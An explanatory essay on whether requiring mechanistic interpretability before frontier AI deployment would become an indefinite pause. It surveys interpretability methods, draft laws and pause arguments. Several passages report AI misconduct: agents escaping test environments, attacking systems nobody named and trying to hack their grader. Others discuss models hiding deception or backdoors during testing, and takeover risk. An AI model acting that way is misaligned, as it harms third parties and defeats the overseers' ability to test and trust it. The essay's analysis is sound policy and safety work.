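# Requiring mechanistic understanding before frontier AI is deployed: would it amount to an indefinite pause?

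## What an understanding requirement would demand, and how it becomes a pause

An understanding requirement would let a developer deploy an AI model, meaning release it to customers or the public, only after someone has explained to a set standard how the model works inside. It would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, such as the large language models behind current chatbots and coding agents. The companies that build these models can't explain in any detail why the models behave as they do, and the science that might explain it is young and could need decades. Critics therefore regard the requirement as, in effect, a moratorium. Some supporters accept that description and would wait as long as it takes, while others would set a deadline to push the research forward. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an explanation and which activities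 have to stop in the meantime.

### Why the makers do not know

An ordinary program does what a programmer wrote. If a food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, someone coded the tipping screen. To make a neural network, developers choose a design, a body of data and a training procedure. The procedure then adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network's outputs score well. Nobody writes the steps by which the finished network turns a question into an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the resulting mechanisms. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compares the process to growing a plant in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. The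 gardener sets the conditions but has little say over the plant's exact shape.

So the makers have every number in the network and can watch every calculation, but still lack an explanation of how it works. The network may also have learned a method that no person would have guessed. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. A person would add and carry, but the network used a method built from Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards.

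Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover such methods, explaining a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers split the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. Even choosing the parts is hard. The obvious choice is neurons, units that each produce a single number called an activation. Early work on image models found neurons that responded to cars or to wheels. It also traced the connections between them, showing that the car neuron responded when wheel neurons detected wheels lower down in the picture. In language models, however, most single neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas.

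The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. For example, two neurons can store three concepts if each concept is a different mix of the two activations, like three arrows at equal angles on a flat page. Reading one concept then picks up a little of the other two, but this error does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together.

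Researchers call a concept recovered from this tangle a feature. Their main tool for finding features has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a very long dictionary. Anthropic used it to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for music genres that express discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more features.

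Features that act on one another in sequence form a circuit. Anthropic's researchers traced one by asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activated a "Texas" feature through a circuit for one place being inside another, and "Texas" and "capital" together activated "Austin". The model's answer includes only Austin, but the tracing revealed the middle step, which shows that the model reasoned in two stages.

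How would anyone check such a story? A common test is activation patching, which Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, set out formally. Suppose a researcher has the Dallas question and a twin question about Oakland, to which the answer is Sacramento. The researcher runs the model on the Oakland question, but at one component, *k*, pastes in the activation from the Dallas run. Let *F* measure how strongly the model favours "Austin" over "Sacramento". The component's score is

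$$\Delta_F(k) = F(\text{Oakland run with } k \text{ patched}) - F(\text{Oakland run})$$

and a large score is evidence that *k* carries the information "Texas". It is somewhat delicate evidence. Lan and colleagues warn that measuring *F* in probabilities instead of the raw scores behind them can reorder which components appear to matter. High scores for every part of a proposed circuit do not settle the matter either, since the researcher must also show that the circuit does worse when any one part is missing. In 2025 Anthropic had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and expected a model to contain millions.

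### Four standards a rule could use

The strictest rule would demand a complete account of the model's mechanisms. A drafter could borrow a definition from Sharkey and colleagues, under which understanding a network's decision-making means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs. (Their definition is also met, more loosely, by using that knowledge to achieve some other practical goal, such as more precise control.) Nobody can predict a frontier model's behaviour this way in late 2026. Even in a model far smaller than the current ones, researchers have found only thirty million features out of perhaps a billion. There may not even be one complete account to find. Lan and colleagues cite work suggesting that several distinct circuits can match the same behaviour equally well, which would leave a regulator comparing rival explanations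 that all fit.

A rule could instead leave most of the model unexplained and require proof that it contains no dangerous mechanism, such as a disposition to deceive or a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour). This demands less in one respect, since nobody would have to explain how the model finds rhymes. But the proof would have to cover the parts of the model that nobody has labelled. Inspectors can search for a concept they have already thought of by training a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations. Probes detect correlations and may miss the actual causes, and a probe for one kind of deceit gives no information about a kind that nobody imagined. A feature that seems to stand for a concept also sometimes fails to fire when the concept is there. A scan that finds no dangerous mechanism is therefore weak evidence that the model has none, and no developer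 can supply the proof in late 2026. In practice, it may take nearly as much knowledge as a complete account of the model.

Still, the safety argument leads most directly to this standard. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) ask whether anyone can credibly claim that a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. They conclude that nobody can fully establish alignment, the match between an AI system's goals and human ones, without interpretability. If they are right, external testing alone could not fully establish that a model is aligned, however well it behaved.

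Reliable detection of most serious problems is a looser standard, because it replaces proof with a success rate. Amodei likens the aim to a medical scan, and gave Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. A legislator would have to define which problems are serious, how many false alarms are tolerable, and what "most" is measured against, since nobody has a full list of the problems in a real model. Researchers partly get round the lack of a list by planting flaws in a model and counting how many the inspectors find, but the field has not agreed on a pass mark. Orgad and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that interpretability lacks the clear signals of success that benchmarks give the rest of machine learning. They also cite a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often did better than interpretability methods at steering a model's behaviour,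 though steering differs from detection, so that result bears on the standard only indirectly. As of late 2026, no one has shown reliable detection for a frontier model, but of the standards still out of reach it looks the nearest.

The loosest rule would require developers to disclose whatever inspection of a model's internals they had done. Every developer could comply today. Anthropic, for example, could describe how it examined internal activations during a safety audit of Claude in 2025. A developer that had inspected nothing could say so and still release its model. In 2025, Amodei preferred disclosure to a mandate because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do".

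### From a condition to a moratorium

If a legislature adopts one of the standards that nobody can meet, developers cannot lawfully release any new models, just as under a ban. A written ban lasts until it expires or legislators repeal it, whereas the conditional rule blocks releases until some developer passes the test. Nobody knows when that will be. In 2025 Amodei bet that a dependable scan was five to ten years away, and other forecasts are much longer. Such a rule is a de facto moratorium because it stops releases without explicitly banning them.

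Deployment could also stop again after developers first meet the requirement. Each new model has to pass separately, and larger models are harder to explain, so a method that worked on one generation might fail on the next. Amodei describes a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Interpretability could catch up once and then fall behind again.

An understanding requirement would also need someone to decide whether an explanation is correct. Lan and colleagues recount how two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that both were partly right and that their methods differed too much for the results to be compared. The field has no standard procedure for auditing such claims, so a developer and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether the developer had explained its model. The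 outcome would then depend largely on the burden of proof. The pause would continue if the developer had to prove its explanation correct, but if the regulator had to prove it wrong, the requirement would weaken into something close to disclosure.

Whether an understanding requirement amounts to an indefinite pause depends on what it demands. Disclosure would delay deployment only by the time the paperwork takes. Developers might never meet a demand for a complete account, and the two demands in between would produce pauses of unknown length. Drafters would also have to decide whether the law covers models already in use, none of which would pass the stricter tests. Applying those tests to them would mean a recall, while an exemption would let the public keep using unexplained models.

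### Stopping deployment, internal use or training

A developer can train a frontier model, use it in-house, and release it, and a rule could cover one of these activities without covering the others. The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill published by the Office of Rep. Trahan, begins its definition of "deploy" with making a model available in commerce to a third party. If an understanding requirement covered only that, a company could keep training larger models and using them internally, including to design their successors. Customers would stop getting new models, but capabilities would keep growing inside the company.

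Some of the incidents that have alarmed legislators involved unreleased models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs, a California Democrat, on companies whose models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and allied groups referred to loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models and asked that models be examined before both internal and external deployment. A bar on release alone would not prevent such incidents, except perhaps by making the models less profitable to build.

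Barring internal use would reach them, but researchers have to run a model to explain it, so the rule would need an exemption for study. The boundary of that exemption would be hard to police. Anthropic already uses AI systems to label the features that its tools find, and it is unclear whether an unexplained model that helps to explain another model is being studied or being used.

A ban on training would be the most direct way to halt the growth of capabilities, but it fits an understanding requirement worst because there is no network to explain before training. Lawmakers could instead require developers to explain the current generation of models before training the next, or to pause training runs partway through for inspection. A milder option is pacing, in which a regulator slows the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

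### The law in December 2026

Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 makes deployment conditional on understanding a model's internals. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that the European Union reworked its act in 2023 to cover generative models. Under the act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. They can do all of this without explaining any of a model's internal circuits. A separate provision, for high-risk uses such as hiring, requires enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output and use it sensibly, but does not require an explanation of the computations behind that output.

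SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois goes further by requiring annual independent audits of frontier models, and is the first state to do so, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. California comes fairly close to the disclosure standard, since a developer could describe its interpretability work in a published framework, but SB 53 does not require anyone to examine a model's internal workings.

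President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary pre-release framework and disclaimed any authority for compulsory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's actions since April nonetheless amount to licensing in practice.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter *Transformer*, compares the three serious frontier AI bills before Congress. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The comparison mentions no condition about a model's internals in any of the bills.

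- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the evaluation.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent evaluators as well, and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version included emergency orders that, as BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, summarises them, could restrict development as well as deployment.
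- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Jacobs and two colleagues, would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment, against standards that the government sets. It would also let officials impose "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which is pacing. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

A June 2026 discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act named interpretability as one of several security topics on which a federal centre would write voluntary guidelines, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would instead impose a moratorium explicitly. *Reason* magazine reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and others with listed "precursor"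 traits, and pause advanced development.

Even the groups pressing hardest for regulation have mostly not asked for an understanding requirement. The minimum safeguards in the letter from ARI and its allies are binding government standards, mandatory independent evaluation and room for stronger state laws. But an understanding requirement might not need its own bill. Under the SAFE AI Act, officials would write the safety standards, and under the MONITOR Act they would grant or refuse approval. If the final texts left enough discretion, an agency could make explaining a model's internals one of its tests, and the agency would then choose among the four standards instead of Congress.

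## The case that the requirement is an unjustified moratorium

Critics of an understanding requirement object to the form of the rule. Nobody can yet meet the stricter standards, or say when anyone will, so the rule would ban new models while appearing only to regulate them. Critics also argue that stopping a whole class of products takes a stronger justification than testing each one does, and they do not think anyone has supplied it. Someone can hold these objections without thinking that interpretability is useless or that AI is safe.

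Suppose developers have ten new models ready and one of them is dangerous. A safety test that works blocks that one and lets the other nine through, so its supporters need only show that it reliably tells dangerous models from harmless ones. A test that all ten fail blocks the nine harmless models too and doesn't help officials identify the dangerous one. Its supporters then have to show that releasing the dangerous model would do more harm than the other nine would do good, for however long the wait lasts.

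In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose wrote that governments do not pause most new technologies, so "the burden of proof is on those who advocate for such a moratorium". She was writing about a halt to AI research, but if an understanding requirement works as a moratorium, its supporters have the same burden of proof.

Laws that require explanations already keep AI out of some markets. Amodei gives the example of mortgage assessments, where lenders must legally be able to explain their decisions, and calls the opacity of the models "literally a legal blocker". That restriction is narrow. It lets people who are refused a loan find out why, and lenders can use other methods. An understanding requirement for frontier models would extend the restriction to every use, including tasks such as fixing a bug or translating a menu, where nobody is entitled to an explanation.

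Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a similar complaint about a California copyright bill in *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026). The bill would require developers to list the registered copyrighted works they train on. But the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against, and some owners register works without depositing a copy that the public can see. Mullin calls compliance "practically impossible" and expects the bill to entrench the largest companies. The parallel with interpretability is imperfect, because researchers may one day explain a neural network but no research programme will produce the missing copyright records.

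### Amodei on mandates and on pausing

Amodei is hard to place among the critics because he strongly favours understanding these systems. His April 2025 essay calls it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant" of how very powerful AI systems work. He objected to a mandate because nobody could say what it should require, "at least at this stage". That objection lapses once somebody writes a workable test. Twenty months later nobody has, so it still holds against the stricter standards. It never applied to disclosure, which he favoured partly because it would show the public which companies were behaving more responsibly.

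He opposes a pause for other reasons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes developers can build AI safely. The third matters most for an understanding requirement. If developers can make models safe with the methods they will have anyway, waiting for a full explanation adds little safety.

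Amodei offers limited support for that belief. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rejects it in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland does not think anyone is a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, and he wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible, but that leaves the judgement to a company that makes its money from the models.

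He has also changed his position on slowing AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he says a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have used the time well. He compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the models of 2026 are worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so he now favours pacing, though not a halt to training. His November outline for legislation has five principles, which include risk assessments, outside audits and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, but not interpretability.

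### The 2023 arguments against a pause

Belrose thought a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe in three ways. It would confine safety researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, the leading model of the time. It would push development underground or into countries with looser rules. And it would make progress sudden once it ended, because chip makers would have kept improving their chips in the meantime. She took the historical trend from 2006 to 2021, in which the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. If that continued through a pause of *t* years, the same budget would afterwards buy

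$$2^{t/2.5}$$

times as much computing power. That is 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times after twenty. Developers could put all of it to use at once, and would have little time to find the faults in one model before a much stronger one arrived. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, which summarised the debate, describes the objection as replacing gradual progress with sudden progress.

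A longer pause would lead to a larger jump in capability when it ended, so this objection is strongest against a rule that could last for decades. But it assumes that the law would stop training. If the law covered only deployment, developers would use better chips as they became available, and their safety staff would keep studying stronger models. The public would still face a jump, with no new models for years and then some that were several generations ahead of anything it had used. The worry that a pause would leave researchers with only weak models to study is also out of date. A pause that began now would leave them with the models of 2026, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

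Belrose referred readers to Matthew Barnett, who took part in the same debate, on the danger of a pause that never ends. Barnett described three ways this could happen. Legislators could write an indefinite ban. They could keep extending a temporary one, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy became part of a permanent phase-out. Or they could set conditions so strict that hardly anyone builds anything, which Barnett thought partly explained why American nuclear capacity had barely grown since 1990.

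An understanding requirement would take the third route, which Barnett more or less predicted. He doubted that companies required to prove their systems safe before release could do so in decades, or perhaps even centuries, without an incredible breakthrough in interpretability. Meanwhile, training would keep getting cheaper, so more countries and groups could afford it. Barnett concluded that enforcing the requirement for that long would probably take a world government with intrusive surveillance powers. Such a government would risk permanent tyranny, which Belrose regarded as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

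Neither argument rules out regulation. Barnett was sympathetic to licences for deploying powerful systems and to compulsory liability insurance. He also accepted that a global police state would be less bad than an AI catastrophe, if the catastrophe were clearly imminent. But in 2023 he found the arguments for such a catastrophe abstract and short of evidence about real systems. There is more evidence now. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The incident makes the worry less abstract, but it falls well short of showing that catastrophe is imminent, since the damage was minimal and nobody was hurt.

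The surveillance objection came up again in November 2026 at the New York Times's DealBook Summit, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*. Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. He would exempt narrow models such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and let companies keep selling access to their existing models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

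Hodak's point is a good argument against a ban that has to last for decades. It is weaker for the next few years, while the largest training runs still need data centres too big to hide. It is weaker still against a rule on deployment, because a company cannot sell a model to the public in secret, so officials could enforce the rule much as they enforce rules on selling cars. Open-weight models are an exception, since someone could post one anonymously. But a rule on deployment alone would not cover internal use, so supporters have to choose between a version that is easy to enforce and one that covers more of the danger.

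### Regulating design or regulating results

In *Design Mandate Proposals Threaten American AI Leadership* (2025), Daniel Lyons of the American Enterprise Institute argues that "the law should focus on outputs", not on training or a model's internals. His precedent is the US Supreme Court's 1984 Betamax decision. The entertainment industry wanted to stop Sony selling its video recorder, which buyers largely used to infringe copyright. The Court refused because the machine also had substantial lawful uses, and left the studios to pursue the people who broke the law. Lyons believes that American law has mostly treated new technologies this way since, intervening only after actual harm, and that the country leads in technology as a result. Rules on design, in his view, raise the cost of entering the market, protect rich incumbents from start-ups and make products more alike.

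He was criticizing a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, a harm that suits his approach because a person whom an algorithm treats unfairly can sue, a court can examine the decisions, and no single decision is a disaster. Supporters of an understanding requirement fear harms so large that a lawsuit afterwards would be useless. The Betamax precedent also concerned people who misused a machine that did what they told it to, whereas the agents in the 2026 incident chose targets no user had given them. A court could still hold the developer liable, and Amodei wants to keep that liability, but in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he denies that liability alone can ensure safety.

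Lyons's point about the cost of entry applies better to an understanding requirement. The requirement would not prescribe a design, but only companies that could afford a large interpretability team would have much chance of meeting it.

### Medicines that nobody can explain

Critics can also point out that society accepts plenty of useful things it cannot explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody knew how it relieved pain until the pharmacologist John Vane worked out the main mechanism in 1971. A rule requiring that explanation before sale would have kept aspirin off the market for 72 years. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still argue about how they cause unconsciousness. American regulators require trial evidence that a drug is safe and effective, but they do not require an explanation of how it works. If the mechanism is unknown,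 manufacturers must say so on the label.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made much the same argument on Twitter in 2020. He asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and an AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate that could not explain how it worked. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. Three years later Hinton left Google and said that developers should not scale AI up further "until they have understood whether they can control it", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Godfather of deep learning quits Google and warns of AI dangers*. The two positions are compatible, because knowing whether you can control a system requires less understanding than explaining its mechanism, and an AI surgeon confined to one job is easier to control than a frontier model.

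Belrose applies the same reasoning to minds. Parents cannot see the neurons in a child's brain, yet most children absorb the values of their culture fairly well. Developers are better placed, since they can read and change every number in a network. She calls neural networks "white boxes" because of this access, without claiming that developers understand the internals.

The usual reply is that drug trials work because human bodies, despite some variation, respond to a drug in the same way after approval as during the trial. A drug also can't detect that it is being tested, whereas a model might, and might behave better until it is approved. Amodei compares looking for deceit in a model's behaviour to asking people whether they are terrorists: you may learn something, but you can't rely on the answer. The agents in the 2026 incident went further and, by Amodei's account, tried to hack the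 grader that was evaluating them.

Belrose counters that training adjusts the whole network, including its hidden parts, towards whatever improves its score. A secret plan to harm people does not improve the score, so training should tend to remove it. This may well be right about plans that are useless during training. But cheating the grader can raise the score, and training would then reinforce the habit.

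The reply about drugs goes too far in one respect. A released model can have fixed parameters, and in that sense it is steadier than a human body, although its surroundings change as users give it new tools, new tasks and other AI agents to work with. A model normally gains nothing by hiding ordinary faults, such as buggy code or bad arithmetic, so trials under realistic conditions can measure them much as they measure a drug's side effects. The cure rate of Hinton's surgeon is evidence of this kind, because it comes from real patients. The reply does hold for deception, where good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of good behaviour later. That justifies inspecting models for deception before release, but not demanding an explanation of everything else they do.

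Critics who rely on the comparison with drugs also give up some of Belrose's presumption that new technology may go ahead, because drug law forbids the sale of every new medicine until its maker has shown it to be safe and effective. A critic could accept that and still object to an understanding requirement, because drug makers know which trials to run and some of their drugs pass.

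## The case for waiting however long understanding takes

Some people support an understanding requirement even though they accept that it could stop releases for years or decades. Like the critics, they can cite drug law, which makes a company wait if its trials take a long time. They think AI developers, unlike drug makers, don't know which trials to run and so have more to prove before they release anything.

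*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that a test before sale is useful only if a theory connects its result to what happens afterwards. Safety officials crash a car at 50 km/h, and because force equals mass times acceleration, they can infer that a car which protects its passengers at that speed will also protect them in a slower crash. Drug trials rely on biology and pharmacology to choose participants who resemble the patients who will later take the drug. Nobody has a comparable theory for neural networks. In the paper's example, a talking toy must refuse dangerous requests, but in the regulator's test every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help" and no safe one does. A toy that had learned only to refuse requests containing that word would get full marks, and would then explain bomb-making to a child who asked without using it.

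A larger and more varied test would catch that trick. Stanovsky and colleagues still argue that nobody can know whether any test, however large, predicts a model's later behaviour. This claim is too strong for ordinary faults such as buggy code, but harder to dismiss for rare or hidden ones. They would require human approval wherever the stakes are high and warnings to users elsewhere, which is milder than a ban.

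Supporters of waiting argue that the developer should have to prove that its model is safe. The developer chose to build the model, will profit from it and has the best access to it, while the people a catastrophe would kill never agreed to the risk. If tests cannot prove the model safe but an explanation of how it works might, supporters say the developer should produce that explanation.

The requirement would delay deployment by one year if researchers were a year from explaining a frontier model, and by thirty only if they were thirty years away. Supporters think a wait that long would be justified, because releasing ever stronger models with so little understanding of them would be reckless. But pharmacologists didn't discover how aspirin works until 72 years after it was first sold, and their ignorance didn't make it more dangerous. Supporters therefore have to show that ignorance about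 AI is different. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the usual reason in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*: AI systems are getting better at pursuing goals, and nobody can adjust a network's parameters by hand to give it a chosen goal.

### The argument from reversibility

Regulators can go wrong by holding back a safe model or by letting through a dangerous one. If they hold back a safe model, they can discover the mistake and release the model later, and the public will have lost some years of its benefits. If they let through a model that kills everyone, or takes control and keeps it, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. Supporters of waiting would therefore accept many needless delays to avoid one such release, even if they thought a catastrophe fairly unlikely.

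In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" next to those of underregulation. She does not worry much about badly written rules either, because they will often just slow AI down more than anyone intended, which she considers a small mistake.

Her post *AI pause: the case for ASAP*, from mid-2026, applies the same thinking to timing. Grace argues against waiting until models are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research, as many people favour. She doubts that anyone could stop at the right moment, since a pause takes time to arrange and capabilities would keep growing meanwhile. She also expects a first pause to make a second one easier. Readers disputed this by citing Covid, when people had agreed in the abstract that emergency measures might be necessary but then quarrelled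 over the actual measures. One commenter thought there was about a 50% chance that an early pause would make a later one less likely.

The argument from reversibility has two difficulties. First, a government can reverse a decision to wait, but it can't undo everything that happened during the wait, such as deaths from diseases that AI would have helped to cure. Second, the argument has no natural stopping point. As long as any doubt about catastrophe remains, another year of delay looks small beside a permanent loss, in the fortieth year as much as in the first. Supporters need to say what they expect the extra time to achieve and what result would satisfy them.

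### What would end the pause

The best-known proposal for waiting sets no end date. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published its Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, at least until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon among the signatories, and the institute has since counted more than 71,000 signatures.

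The statement's two conditions for lifting the ban, scientific consensus on safety and public support, do not include mechanistic understanding. Scientists might reach a consensus without it, or have it and still disagree about safety. Meeting both conditions would not oblige anyone to lift the ban, because the wording only rules out lifting it earlier. Public support may be the harder condition to meet. Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites the organisers' polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo.

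Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned the idea into a draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about four times that many. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and that limit would need approval and monitoring. People could still use existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

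The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, and some arithmetic shows why a long pause needs this. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so an unmonitored group running them flat out would reach the limit in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1.58 \times 10^{16}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds}$$

or about two years. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After five years of such progress, the same group could match today's two-year run in three days. Over decades, ordinary home computers might become dangerous. The drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that governments could abuse the monitoring.

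They expect the halt to last "potentially decades". Five years might cut the risk substantially, in their view, but might not be enough, and nobody knows how hard alignment will prove. They suggest several conditions for ending it:

- a strong alignment research field that has been solving problems successfully for years
- an established consensus that its methods work on superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems
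- a globally monitored project to carry out further development with due caution

World leaders could add other conditions, such as a plan for mass unemployment. Interpretability would probably help meet the first two conditions, but the draft does not require it.

Lifland sets a similar standard in his December 2026 post. He wants to prevent existentially dangerous AI until "we know with high confidence" how to build it safely, which he thinks will take many years of slowdown. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he would immediately pause AI research and development, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a deal. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing, so his pause could end with nobody understanding the models any better.

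In the scenario *AI 2040*, his colleagues at the AI Futures Project describe what success might look like. The American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes co-author Thomas Larsen on spreading development over "maybe a decade or so", with companies in several countries still scaling up slowly. This is more a slowdown than a halt, and it has a rough length. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that capping the share of computing power that companies spend on improving capabilities would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to build a more durable regime.

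Dan Hendrycks proposes an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Constantin reports that he used to favour narrow technical rules but now wants "a more blunt intervention" because, he says, companies blocked those rules for years. During the pause, he would have companies make their models more reliable and secure, close backdoors and help patch critical infrastructure. These tasks suggest that he is waiting more for robust systems than for ones we understand, though better interpretability would help find the backdoors.

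Paul Christiano's proposal is narrower. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, spoke as a private citizen in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He puts the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than 1%, and wants companies to pause algorithmic progress (developing better methods for building AI) until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He reasons that a company may later need to stop if it sees its models going wrong, and that stopping would achieve little if someone had stolen the model and carried on.

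A company could meet that condition without explaining a single circuit. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets Christiano as wanting both alignment and security to be ready. But by Patel's account, Christiano hopes AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence during the intelligence explosion, which is very different from waiting until humans understand those systems.

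The leading advocates of a pause are mostly waiting for something other than mechanistic understanding. Requiring understanding would be stricter than their proposals because it would block a model that experts were convinced was safe on other evidence. It would also be looser, because a developer could release an explained model despite poor security and public opposition. Most of these advocates also want to stop training or research, which a rule on deployment would not restrict. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares blocking only dangerous deployments to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge.

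### Would anyone lift it?

The argument from reversibility assumes that people would restart AI development once it was safe. Grace thinks there is little risk that they would fail to do so "for an extremely long time", though she allows that she may be missing something. She compares the worry to that of a person on fire who does not want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its developers believe, people will not forget about it. She also sees no reason to assume that today's society is so much better at acting than later ones that it must decide for them now.

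Three weeks later, the LessWrong user wolajacy (2026) replied in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that restarting would be hard. The user argues that AI progress depends on better chips and a surge of investment, and that the investment depends on momentum, so a pause would scare investors off and probably bring on an AI winter, a long slump in funding. The user considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

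The slump is plausible, but it is weak evidence that development would never restart. Better chips would keep lowering the price of a training run, so a restart would need less money each year. Belrose's fear of a sudden leap after a pause is based on this same trend. A long pause could end in a leap or in permanent stagnation, but falling costs make stagnation less likely.

Institutions are a more serious obstacle than investors. Under the draft treaty, the limits would stay unless both the United States and China agreed to relax them. Scher and colleagues intend this as protection against short-term pressure. Members would review the treaty every three years, but it has no expiry date and the reviews would not end it. A country that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and other members could still use force against it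 if it moved towards superintelligence.

The officials in charge would have reasons to keep the ban. They might share the blame for a catastrophe if they lifted it too early, but they would rarely face the people harmed by keeping it ten years too long, most of whom would never know what they had missed. The agency's budget and its inspectors' jobs would also depend on the ban. Past bans have sometimes outlasted their purpose, and one commenter on Grace's earlier post expected pause advocates to end up "making it permanent".

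Grace's argument makes a permanent stop look unlikely, but it gives much less assurance against a pause that overruns by ten or twenty years. She could reply that even this would be a minor error compared with extinction. Her case would then depend on how bad those extra years would be, rather than on the pause ending when it should.

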